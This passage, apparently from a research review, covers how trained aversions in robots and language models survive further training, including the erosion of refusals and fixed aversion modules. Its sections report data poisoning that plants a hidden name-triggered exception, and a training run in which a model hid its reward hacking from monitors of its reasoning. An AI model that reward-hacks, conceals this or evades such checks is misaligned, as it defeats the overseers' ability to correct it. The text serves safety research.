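Replay preserves behaviour in the situations the designer has stored. Wołczyk and colleagues recorded what the pretrained agent did in old situations and penalised it for acting differently in them. The robot arm then completed its whole sequence 80% of the time. For an aversion, the record would show the robot backing away from the plate, so the robot would not need to be burned again. However, the designer needs to know which situations to store, and replay requires storage and extra computation. Replay can also interfere with new learning. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tried it on a simulated running robot that lost and regained its legs. With replay, the robot's final reward was 505, compared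 with 2,079 for ordinary training.

Weight anchoring needs no old examples during the new training. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, adds the penalty

λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ∗)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ∗ is its value after pretraining, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the weight's importance, which depends on how strongly it affects the probability of the old actions. At the plate, b is four times as important as w, so the way to learn the floor with the smallest penalty is to change w more, which in this example protects the aversion perfectly. Results are less clear-cut in large networks. Anchoring did better than ordinary fine-tuning in all three of Wołczyk and colleagues' tasks, but other methods did better still, and in NetHack its performance eventually declined again. In Shenfeld and colleagues' image network, the change in the weights explained only 58% of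 the variation in forgetting, even after they adjusted for importance.

Freezing fixes some weights completely, so the network can no longer adjust them to learn anything new. The designer also has to choose the right weights to freeze. Freezing w makes the robot's aversion disappear faster than using no remedy, because all the change then happens in b. If the old and new behaviours have separate weights, training the new one leaves the old one untouched, as Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan point out. But the network may still stop using the old behaviour, because the probability it gives each one can change.

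All these remedies preserve mistakes as well, such as fear of a plate that somebody has unplugged for good.

### From skills to aversions

Most of this evidence is about skills, such as solving equations or playing a game. Coursey and colleagues came closer to testing an aversion. Their simulated robot arm had to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then do all three again, and it was not supposed to tip a mug of coffee that stood in the way. One agent learned under a limit on how much it could tip the mug. Both times the task changed from the tap to the button, the agent tipped the mug much more for a while, even though the rule about the mug had not changed.

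The researchers conclude that the agent forgot the rule. It may instead have lost the skill of reaching the button without hitting the mug. The limit remained in force throughout, so the agent could relearn in either case, spilling some coffee in the process.

Weight anchoring alone didn't stop an arm from tipping the mug, but that arm had never been penalized for tipping it, so it had no aversion to preserve. An earlier study by the same group, *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2025), also found that an agent with anchored weights ignored safety to earn more reward. When Coursey and colleagues added a penalty for tipping to the reward, total tipping fell by about 80%, but the arm's success rate fell from 88% to 14%. Tipping can fall simply because the arm has become less capable. The same penalty method worked better on the running robot, where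 violations of a speed limit fell by 94% and reward fell by only a fifth.

Collateral erosion should affect aversions as well as skills, since changes to shared weights can shift the probability of any action. The amount of damage may differ. A small change in the weights can ruin a long skill, because one wrong step makes it fail, whereas an aversion may only require one action to stay unlikely. However, an aversion may need to be more reliable than a skill, because a robot that steps onto a dangerous plate 1% of the time may not be good enough, while a 1% failure rate is usually acceptable for a skill.

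A lost aversion is also easier to miss than a lost skill like arithmetic, which shows up as lower scores. A robot that has lost its fear of hot plates behaves normally until it encounters one. Chen and colleagues included two sets of safety questions among their tasks, but their headline figures average these results with those from all the other tasks.

A lower score also does not prove that training has erased anything. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which a little retraining or a carefully chosen prompt brought back abilities that language models seemed to have forgotten. If a prompt alone restores an aversion, training had only suppressed it, but fast relearning does not show whether the aversion was suppressed or erased.

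## Do language models keep their trained refusals through further training?

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text, and the model may continue a request for help with a robbery much as it would a request for a recipe. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests, usually through supervised fine-tuning on example answers that include refusals, followed by reinforcement learning.

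Most of a released model's safety behavior may come from supervised fine-tuning. Google DeepMind gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash supervised fine-tuning alone. On tests of unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating at programming tasks, these models scored much like the released versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The researchers hadn't expected this, and they don't claim it holds for other families of models.

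When a company fine-tunes a finished model for a use such as school tutoring, its trained refusals are an installed aversion. Unlike a rat's genes, the weights that hold these refusals can change during later learning. Someone also chooses the training, and can include reminders to refuse, test the model afterwards and go back to a saved copy.

### Harmless training, fewer refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two chat models on a widely used collection of harmless instructions and answers. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the answers. The share graded most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Mixing 250 examples of refusals into GPT-3.5 Turbo's training lowered its share to 21.8%, but 1,000 examples did no better. Qi and colleagues suggested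 that the models might have forgotten their safety training, or that learning to be helpful might make them less likely to refuse.

A later explanation is that safety training mainly changes how answers begin. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Qi and others for this view. A language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time, and each choice depends on what it has already written, so an answer that opens with "I can't help with that" will usually continue as a refusal. Nearly all the answers in a harmless dataset comply with the request from the start, so training on them would directly affect the opening words that a refusal depends on.

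Models become much less likely to open a response with a refusal after training on harmful data. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), such training cut the probability from between 52% and 92%, depending on the model, to between 3% and 7%. A defence applied during training kept it between 34% and 77%.

Newer models also lose refusals through training on harmless data. Cao and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Training on general or coding instructions had this effect in 81 of 90 versions, while training on maths problems or medical exam questions did so in only 3 of 48, all 3 of them versions of the same model. Even with the same model and data, three runs typically differed by 5 points, and in one case by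 26.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports larger losses. After training on just 100 harmless examples, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 75.4% of harmful requests, up from 6.2%. Its score on a general-knowledge test fell less, from 69% to 55%. Refusals survived much better when training adjusted only a small set of added weights. The rate of harmful answers was 2.4% after 100 examples, but 44.8% after 5,000.

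These are fairly small models, and none of the training was reinforcement learning. The largest commercial models could keep their refusals better, but neither study tested them.

### What changes inside the model

A model that refuses less may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may distinguish them as well as before and answer anyway. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to tell the two kinds of request apart using the original model's internal activity. They applied these probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. The table shows how much of the original separation remained in the median model.

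| Where the probe reads the activity | Models that kept their refusals | Models with weakened refusals |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the request | 101% | 103% |
| Just before the answer begins | 87% | 38% |

At the end of the request, the separation between harmful and harmless requests was intact, even in a model that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, harmful requests had become more similar to harmless ones, and those the model then complied with had shifted the most. Most of this shift happened in the first eighth of training, before most of the rise in harmful answers.

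The probes did less well on requests from unfamiliar sources. On these requests, models with weakened refusals kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer. A probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not be using it.

Language models probably don't learn to recognise harm from safety training, though. Cao and colleagues mention studies in which probes could detect harmfulness in models that had only been pretrained. A model can still register a request as harmful after losing its aversion to answering, just as a rat can still smell a fox after losing its dislike of the smell. Safety training has to link recognition to refusal, and that link had changed in the fine-tuned models.

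Guo and colleagues looked for traces of the link by translating each layer's activity at the start of the answer into the words it favoured. In the fine-tuned model, support for refusal words still grew through the later layers, but support for compliance words grew earlier and ended higher. By this measure, the model still had a tendency to refuse, but a stronger tendency to comply outweighed it.

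They also copied the final layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. This does little to show where in the network the damage began, because the final layer's activity almost completely determines the next word, so copying it should restore the refusal wherever the damage started.

### Are lost refusals suppressed or erased?

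Refusals come back quickly with retraining. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples were enough to reduce harmful answers to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and that 50 were enough after training on 5,000. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) used a single safety example to repair models trained on harmful data. Changing which model wrote the example made a difference of only 1 or 2 percentage points.

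As with animals, quick relearning doesn't prove that the old refusals were still stored. If pretraining already lets a model recognise harm, ten examples might be enough to teach refusal to a model that never had safety training. A model that refused everything would also score 0%. General test scores mostly held steady after the repair, so blanket refusal is unlikely, but those tests don't measure whether the model started refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous.

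Better evidence comes from a test that changed no weights. After the harmless training, Guo and colleagues made each copy of Llama begin its answers with an apology. Before the harmless training, they had given some of the copies extra safety training, with either 256 or about 10,000 examples.

| Extra safety training | Harmful answers | Harmful answers after a forced apology |
|---|---|---|
| 256 examples | 85.7% | 34.9% |
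| About 10,000 examples | 59.6% | 2.1% |

The copy with more safety training seems to have kept more of it, although this didn't show in its answers before the apology. The apology removed 96% of the harmful answers in that copy and only 59% in the other. An apology would make a refusal more likely in almost any language model, because refusals often follow apologies in ordinary text, but that doesn't easily explain the difference between the two copies.

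Fine-tuning may have erased some of the aversion. When Cao and colleagues trained new probes on the fine-tuned models, the separation just before the answer recovered to only 67% of its original size, so the models had rearranged some of the information and lost some. Heavier training probably erases more. After 5,000 harmless examples, the Llama model in the other study scored 28% on the general-knowledge test, where guessing would score 25%, so it had lost far more than its refusals. I think light fine-tuning mostly suppresses or outweighs refusals, but the case for this weakens with longer training.

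### Do models drift back to their pretraining?

One theory holds that fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretrained state like a stretched spring, a property that *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) calls elasticity. The experimenters saved a model at successive stages of training, then trained the earlier version on the later version's data and the later version on the earlier one's. Going backwards was easier in every model and dataset they tried, as measured by training error. As *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains the theory, the pretraining data have a much stronger influence on the model than the safety data because there are vastly more of them. The theory also predicts that the further safety training has moved a model from its pretrained state, the faster it will return.

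Guo and colleagues' results support this prediction only in part. They trained two models on two harmless datasets each. In all four combinations, models with 256 extra safety examples ended up giving more harmful answers than models with none, by 4 to 10 points. Models with 10,000 extra examples did better than those with 256 in all four combinations, by 5 to 26 points, and better than those with none in three. This test is not quite the same as the elasticity experiments, which trained models in the opposite direction from their safety training rather than on harmless data.

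If pretraining has the stronger influence, developers could try to instil the aversion at that stage. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this by adding extra text about well-behaved AI to a model's pretraining data. This model and an ordinary one then went through identical later training. On test questions, the ordinary model chose behaviour that goes against what its designers want 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the extra text.

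A third model was pretrained on extra text about badly behaved AI, and after the same later training it was less misaligned than the ordinary model. The researchers suggest that more exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train a model out of it. However, they found that adding such text in other ways caused lasting harm. The effects of pretraining text can therefore persist through later training, but they don't always go in the expected direction.

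*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) similarly tries to instil values through documents instead of sample conversations. It cites earlier findings that further fine-tuning quickly erases what a model learned in fine-tuning but not what it learned in pretraining.

Other evidence suggests that supervised fine-tuning can override what a model learned in pretraining, and that its effects can last through further training. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models through the stages after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning generally set the values that the models expressed, and the next stage, which trains a model to favour preferred answers, rarely changed them.

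How long a tendency lasts probably depends on what later training rewards, as well as on when the model acquired it. The Gemini models' safety scores, for example, were nearly the same with and without the later training stages, even though fine-tuning by customers can ruin other models' refusals. Google had no reason to reward harmful answers in those stages and may have kept rewarding refusals. If so, the refusals were reinforced throughout, and the scores don't show whether they would have lasted otherwise.

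### When narrow training changes broad conduct

Further training can cause broader misalignment as well as weaken refusals. In 2025 Jan Betley and others reported that training a model to write insecure code could make it misaligned on questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Alignment midtraining for animals* mentions one interpretation, that the model generalises from one kind of bad behaviour to a consistently bad character.

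The damage can also depend on the setting. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on examples of an assistant gaming the grading of minor tasks, each with an instruction that openly asked for this. The technique is meant to tie the bad behaviour to the instruction, so that it doesn't appear without it. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time when the instruction was present, about as often as before training.

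The researchers then replaced 80% of the examples with the model's own ordinary answers, under an ordinary instruction. Although this left far fewer bad examples, misaligned answers rose to 15.7% under the instruction that asked for gaming. They didn't increase under the ordinary instruction, so a developer who tested only with that instruction would have found nothing wrong.

A harmless version shows the effect more clearly. One copy of the model, instructed to answer in German, wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy trained on these lists never answered in German. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, the second copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it didn't. Training only on Michael's lists, but with twenty times as many, produced German at most 4% of the time.

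They explain this with a simple regression model. For illustration, suppose a trait's strength is 3a + b, where a is the weight on the task (writing lists) and b is the weight on the name Michael. The task counts for more because it is the more prominent feature. In Michael's lists both are present, and training needs the total to be 1. Many pairs of weights would do, and training that favours small weights picks the pair with the smallest a² + b²:

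a = 0.3, b = 0.1

The task then accounts for 0.9 of the trait and the name for only 0.1, so a question that mentions Michael but has nothing to do with lists brings out very little German. The ordinary lists have the task without the name or the trait, so they require 3a = 0. That leaves

a = 0, b = 1

and now the name alone brings out the whole trait. Clean data made the poisoned data more effective by showing that the task wasn't responsible.

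So a developer can't judge a set of training examples in isolation, because the same examples may do nothing in one mixture and create a hidden exception to an installed aversion in another. Such an exception resembles setting-dependent fear in mice that stay calm in one box and freeze in another.

Undoing such changes may be harder than restoring refusals. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a model given narrow harmful training scored 95 for misalignment on one question about an image, and still scored 55 after further, harmless training. That is a single answer, but *Alignment midtraining for animals* also cites work in which later fine-tuning repaired a model's behaviour only in chat-like settings.

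### A penalty on what the model writes

When a model is trained to refuse to write something, the writing is itself the behaviour being discouraged, so penalising the text also penalises the behaviour. In other tasks, a model's written reasoning can differ from what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking, where a model gets a good score without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

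*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes details of a small run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was not part of any released model. Talk of hacking in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. In a comparable run without the penalty on the model's reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty very probably caused the fall.

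If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then hacks the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, and those it discussed openly fell by only about 10%. Talk of hacking fell much more than that, so the model probably also wrote less about the hacks it did mention.

The designers wanted an aversion to hacking, but the training produced something closer to an aversion to mentioning it. The model bypassed the penalty, like the robot with tape over its heat sensor. This didn't require planning, because training reinforces whatever avoids the penalty, and leaving out a few words is often easier than solving the task honestly. Google cites the case to illustrate why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

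## Can an aversion be kept in a part of the agent that learning cannot change?

Fine-tuning can weaken a language model's refusals because it changes the same weights that store them. A designer could avoid this by putting the aversion in a separate module that training does not change. The hot-plate robot could have a heat detector and a small fixed circuit beside a network that learns everything else. When the detector responds, the circuit might subtract a penalty from the network's reward, block the wheels or make the robot back away. The network would learn to plan around these responses. It might also control a gate that weakens them, as mice learn to suppress their flight from looming shadows.

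Freezing the module prevents learning from erasing the aversion, but the agent may still outweigh, suppress or bypass it, depending on what the module can detect and do.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argues that the brain has roughly this design. In *Two subsystems* (last revised January 2026), he divides it into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Evolution supplies its learning rules and large-scale wiring, but he says its output is useless to the animal until it has learned something. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth. It runs reflexes and produces the reward signals that train the Learning Subsystem.

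Each subsystem needs its own senses. A mouse's inborn escape from birds requires a detector for expanding dark shapes. The genome can connect a detector in the superior colliculus to an escape circuit in advance. The visual cortex may also learn to recognise such shapes, but which of its neurons do so depends on the mouse's experience, so the genome can't connect them beforehand.

Fixed circuits can respond to a burn, but they have no access to learned concepts such as debt or soy sauce. People still avoid many things they know only as concepts. In *Big picture of motivation*, Byrnes explains this with a set of learned predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict one signal from the Steering Subsystem, such as pain in the arm, goosebumps or crying.

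Suppose a child burns her hand on a hot plate. The pain reaches the Steering Subsystem, which sends a strong negative signal. The predictor for hand pain had not predicted the burn, so it strengthens its connections from neurons that were active just beforehand, including those that represent the plate.

The next day, the child thinks of reaching across the plate for a biscuit. The thought activates the same neurons, and the predictors turn it into a scorecard that rates both a sweet taste and hand pain as likely. The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with information from its own sensory inputs, such as how hungry she is, and gives the thought an overall value, its valence. If the valence is strongly negative, the thought disappears and another takes its place, perhaps walking round the table. If it is positive, the thought persists and can start to control her muscles. In this way,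 a fixed circuit can keep her away from a hot plate without representing hot plates itself.

One of the predictors estimates the valence itself, and the Steering Subsystem uses this estimate when there is no better evidence. When the hand burns, the subsystem replaces the estimate with its own value, and the predictor learns from the difference. The correction can also be in the positive direction. Byrnes mentions an experiment in which animals had learned to expect an unpleasantly salty taste. He suggests that once they were short of salt, the fixed circuits assigned a positive value to the same expectation.

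On this account, the predictors work like value estimates and the fixed circuits like a reward function, so experience can remove the child's fear of the plate but not the pain of a burn. An aversion to something abstract is less protected from learning. Shame at betraying a friend might draw on fixed circuits, but learned connections determine what triggers it, and further learning could change those connections.

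Byrnes presents this as his own view, not a consensus. A sympathetic article in Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details". Recent maps of cell types in the mouse brain provide some support. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, point out that the hypothalamus, brainstem and nearby regions have the greatest variety of neurons, although the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons in total. They argue that learning needs many copies of a few cell types, whereas each inborn drive or reflex needs specialised cells. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of these specialised cells can produce thirst, itch or nausea.

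Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for the idea of the two subsystems and for help with the writing, so their paper isn't an independent endorsement. The variety of cells suggests that genes specify these regions in detail, but it doesn't show that experience leaves them unchanged.

### How fixed is the fixed part?

Neuroscientists have found many changes in the supposedly fixed regions. *Sequential Activation of Lateral Hypothalamic Neuronal Populations during Feeding* lists several in the hypothalamus. Some cells change their responses when an animal learns that a signal means food, and an area that controls aggression responds more strongly after repeated fights. In *Plasticity in the Brainstem*, Kohlmeier and Polli (2020) make a similar case for the brainstem, which has many of the molecules that other regions use to strengthen connections.

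Experience can change even the detection of damage. *A positive feedback loop between sensory and octopaminergic neurons underlies nociceptive plasticity* traces such changes in fly larvae to a loop between sensory neurons and neurons that release octopamine, a chemical messenger. Gorostiza (2018), in *Does Cognition Have a Role in Plasticity of “Innate Behavior”?*, argues more broadly that experience can modify every behaviour to some extent, so none is strictly innate.

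Byrnes accepts that the Steering Subsystem changes, but he distinguishes this from learning in the cortex. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he explains that a learning network may adjust millions of numbers, and what they represent depends on its experience. Other circuits have only a few adjustable settings. One in the mouse hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive if it keeps winning fights, which requires little more than a counter. Another, in rats, increases their appetite for salt after repeated dangerous shortages. The superior colliculus keeps its maps of sights, sounds and eye movements aligned, which Byrnes guesses might take about eight adjustable numbers.

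The designer can test the robot's heat alarm at its weakest setting if experience can only turn the alarm up or down within set limits. But if experience can change what the alarm responds to, there are far too many possibilities to test.

Byrnes's answer fits the fight counter better than it fits the hypothalamic cells that start responding to a signal for food, because the change in those cells looks like ordinary learning by association. He could reply that the learning happens in the predictors and the hypothalamus only receives the result. Researchers could test this by silencing the predictors' connections to those cells after training. If the cells still responded to the signal, the hypothalamus itself would have stored some of the learning.

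An engineer can avoid this problem by freezing the module's weights.

### A penalty, a constraint or a shield

A frozen heat module could affect the robot's behavior in any of three ways. To compare them, suppose the scraps on the near side are worth 1 per trip, the food on the far side is worth either 8 or 80, and every crossing burns the robot once.

With a penalty of 10 per burn, the robot stays with its scraps when the food is worth 8 but crosses every time when the food is worth 80. The module works perfectly in both cases, but the robot accepts the penalty when the food is worth enough.

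A constraint sets a limit on burns instead, say one per 100 trips. A common way to enforce it is to raise the price of a burn until the robot keeps to the limit. The price, λ, is called a multiplier. It starts at 0 and changes after every trip:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(b − 0.01))

Here b is 1 if the robot was burned and 0 if it wasn't, and η is the step size. With η = 0.1, each burn raises λ by 0.099 and each trip without a burn lowers it by 0.001.

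Suppose the robot always picks the option that scores higher at the current λ. With food worth 8, it crosses until λ reaches 7, which takes 71 burns. With food worth 80, it crosses until λ reaches 79, which takes 798 burns. After that, λ slowly falls until crossing is just worthwhile again, the robot crosses once, and λ goes back up. In both cases the robot settles at one crossing per 100 trips, which is the limit.

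The multiplier can therefore grow large enough to outweigh any finite reward, but only after the robot has been burned enough times, and only if the multiplier keeps adjusting. If the designer trains the robot with the poorer food and then freezes λ at about 7, the constraint becomes an ordinary penalty, and food worth 80 outweighs it.

A shield blocks forbidden actions before the robot can carry them out. It enforces a rule that somebody specified in advance, as Maass (2026) notes in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*. If the rule forbids driving onto anything hotter than 50 °C, the robot never gets burned, however valuable the food there is.

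| Power of the module | Food worth 8 | Food worth 80 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 10 per burn | Learns to stay with its scraps | Crosses every time | A large enough reward buys any number of burns |
| Constraint of one burn per 100 trips | 71 burns, then one per 100 trips | 798 burns, then one per 100 trips | The robot gets burned while the price rises |
| Shield | Never crosses | Never crosses | It also blocks crossings that would be justified |

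The shield would stop the robot even if a child were in danger on the far side. It also prevents the burns that would teach the learning network to give crossing a low value, so if the shield fails, the robot may drive onto the plate. The designer can reduce this risk by penalising every blocked attempt, so that the network learns its own aversion.

### Artificial fear and pain

Researchers have built several modules of this kind. Lipton's fear model learned from the agent's own catastrophes, but Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, wanted an agent to fear a danger it had not met in its own training. They used a simulated pavement where an agent has to reach a goal and where entering a forbidden area ends the attempt without any penalty, so an ordinary learner gets no signal that this kind of death is bad.

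The researchers first trained a memory module on 38 short sequences of an agent approaching the danger and 38 of an agent doing something else. They liken this to a parent warning a child about a hot stove. Then, as the agent explored, the module compared the agent's last three views with the stored examples and issued a penalty if the resemblance to danger passed a threshold.

| Agent | Average length of an attempt (150 steps at most) |
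|---|---|
| No fear module | 115 |
| Fear, low threshold (0.25) | 129 |
| Fear, middle threshold (0.60) | 135 |
| Fear, high threshold (0.95) | 108 |
| Earlier fear module, based on single images | 61 |

With low and middle thresholds, the module taught the agent to stay out of danger and helped it last longer, but didn't make it much better at its task. The agent hardly ever reached the goal. Average task reward was at most 0.001 for every agent in the table, compared with 0.769 for an earlier method that started from a known good policy.

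The earlier module did worse than no module. It always gave at least a small penalty, even in safe places, so every extra step made the agent's total worse and the best policy was to die quickly. An aversion module needs to give no penalty when the agent is safe, or the agent may learn to avoid the module's penalties instead of the danger.

A designer could also leave the choice of detector to an outer loop. In *Evolving Afferent Architectures*, Maass, Janzen and colleagues (2026) evolved damage sensors for agents in simulated human bodies that wear out over decades. Each sensor responds to its own mixture of measurements, such as stress and strain, once the mixture passes a threshold. Its activation a changes gradually:

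a(t) = (1 − β) × a(t − 1) + β × response(t)

With a small β, the sensor reacts weakly to a brief jolt and strongly to a long strain. The sensors' combined signal lowers the agent's reward. The agent can also observe this signal, so it can learn to change course when the signal rises. The sensors stay fixed while the policy learns. Evolution then scores each set of sensors by how well the trained agent performs and how much damage its body has suffered.

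The trained policies adapted to the body's age, with 23% fewer high-risk actions. Scoring the sensors after the agent has learned probably also leads evolution to favour sensors that are harder to fool, because if the agent finds a harmful movement they miss, the damage still lowers their score. The reward included a separate penalty for actual damage, so these agents didn't depend on the evolved signal alone.

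### When does it help to remember pain?

Maass's *Nociception as a Control Primitive* gives the pain signal a different power. The agent chooses how to divide its time between kinds of work, and its total felt cost has to stay below a ceiling:

maximise Σ aⱼyⱼ, with Σ aⱼcⱼ ≤ τ

Here aⱼ is the share of time spent on work j, yⱼ is what the work pays, cⱼ is how much it is known to hurt, and τ is the ceiling. Higher pay does not raise the ceiling. But the agent feels how much a job hurts only while doing it, and starts by assuming that untried work doesn't hurt. Maass proves that when the ceiling forces such an agent to change its work, it moves to the best-paid job whose harm it doesn't know, however harmful that job is. If the agent remembers nothing, it assumes every day that no job hurts, so the ceiling never restrains it.

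Maass tested this on 2,000 simulated floor layers, whose knees wear out at different rates. Without a pain signal, they could work until age 55.2 on average. With a signal but no memory beyond the previous day's work, they lasted only until 56.2, because they went back to the heavy work 6.6 times in a working life. With memory, they never went back and lasted until 59.6. About 69% gained working years and none lost any, though 23% produced less over their careers.

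Memory had the opposite effect in a simulated care robot that lifts patients. The robot served for 51.5 months without the pain signal and 323.3 months with it, but remembering past pain shortened its service by 34.2 months. The robot could already work out the load of every activity from its motor signals and a known table of loads, so it didn't need to try a job or remember past pain to know how much the job would hurt.

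Memory mattered again in a simulated fleet where each machine had one kind of work it couldn't tolerate, and only the first incident revealed which. Agents with both the signal and memory lost 15% of their machines, compared with 53% without memory and 55% without the signal. In a rover whose wear was entirely predictable, simple caution achieved most of the benefit, and the signal added only 14.6 months. A pain module therefore seems most useful when the danger differs between individuals and is easy to avoid once they have encountered it.

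These agents' weights didn't change during their lives. The results show how much a fixed signal can benefit an agent that responds to it, but not whether an agent that learns would eventually find a way around it.

### How a learner gets past a fixed module

The simplest failure is when the module can't detect a danger. A detector for the red glow of a hot plate will miss one that is hot but dark. The world can also change so that a fixed trigger no longer fits it. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat now grow earlier or later with the temperature. Lifetime learning can make up for a missing detector only if the agent can sense the harm in some other way. A robot that can feel burns will learn to avoid dark plates.

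A learner also searches for the module's mistakes, even if it has no representation of the module. Suppose a robot can choose among 1,000 routes across hot plates, the module detects the heat on 99% of them, and the robot's reward includes no other penalty for burns. The robot then gets no penalty on the ten routes where the module misses the heat. If it tries every route and keeps the best, it will end up on one of those ten, where the module is wrong despite being right about 99% of all routes.

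This problem gets worse as the learner improves, because the fixed module doesn't improve with it. Byrnes imagines an AI with a built-in drive to increase a bank balance, which would work as intended until the AI became capable enough to borrow money or hack into the bank. He argues that nobody yet knows how to write a drive that would reliably keep a very capable AI under control. A built-in aversion to losing money would have the same weakness, since the AI could avoid seeing a loss by hiding it.

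The agent can also act on the sensor, as people do with painkillers and the robot does with tape. The robot can learn to do this without planning it. If a rag happens to fall over the sensor before a successful crossing, training will reinforce whatever action made it fall. A software agent that can edit its own files may be able to switch the module off.

A designer can make tampering harder by spreading several sensors over the robot and stopping it if they disagree, or by treating a missing signal as a sign of heat. But each of these checks is another fixed detector with its own gaps.

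Finally, the learner may use a gate that the designer gave it on purpose. Let g be the share of the heat penalty that passes through the gate, from 0 to 1. If a burn has a penalty of 5, crossing for food worth 8 scores

8 − 5g

Lowering g always raises this score. If ordinary training on reward controls the gate, every burn lowers g and nothing raises it, so a gate that starts open ends up shut. The module still detects every burn, but its signal no longer affects what the robot does. The aversion is suppressed even though the module's weights have not changed.

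### What should the gate allow?

The gate needs a training signal that the robot can't improve by shutting it. One option is to train it on harm instead of reward. Suppose the gate controls only the alarm set off by the plate's glow. After each contact, it changes by

g ← g + α(h − g)

where h is 1 if the contact burned the robot and 0 if it didn't. With α = 0.1, ten crossings of an unplugged plate lower g from 1 to 0.35, and 44 lower it to 0.01. If the plate is hot, g stays at 1, however good the food is. Following the smoke detector principle, a designer could also let a single burn reset the gate to 1.

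This works only if the gate can't reduce the burn signal, because that signal is the evidence that corrects the gate when it is wrong. The robot can then learn that a particular glow is harmless, but it can't learn to ignore being burned. In Byrnes's model of the brain, direct evidence of damage similarly replaces learned guesses.

The designer can limit the gate in other ways. A minimum of 0.1 would let a tenth of the alarm through even after long experience, so an unusually strong signal could still stop the robot. The gate could also apply to only one plate in one room, so that experience in the kitchen doesn't silence the alarm in the garage. And g could drift back towards 1 over several weeks without contact, in case somebody plugs the plate in again. Each limit makes the robot slower to use what it has learned, so it will sometimes detour around a plate that is safe.

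None of this covers the case where the plate is hot but the robot has a good reason to cross it. The fixed module can't judge the reason, because distinguishing a snack from a child in danger requires learned concepts. It can limit how much harm the robot accepts, and how often, while the learner decides when to accept it.

In the earlier illustration, overriding an aversion helped an animal in 50 of its 1,000 encounters and lost it 20 units in each of the rest. The careful learner overrode its aversion about 52 times in its life and the careless one about 60 times, so a lifetime budget of 60 overrides would hardly affect either of them. But if an animal's judgement failed completely and it overrode the aversion every time, the budget would cut its losses from 19,000 units to at most 1,200. However, an animal that had wasted its budget would have no overrides left for a good opportunity.

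Setting the budget requires some idea of how much damage the body can take. Maass derives the limit on felt load from the point where tissue starts to fail, which avoids guessing how heavily to penalize pain. The signal also grows stronger as the body wears out, so the same work uses up more of the budget. Similarly, a robot's budget for burns could shrink as its wheels deteriorate.

If a single crossing could destroy the robot, even a budget of one is too large. The designer then needs a shield with no gate that the robot can open, and perhaps a way for a person to lift the shield in an emergency. The robot would have to wait for that person, and help would sometimes come too late.
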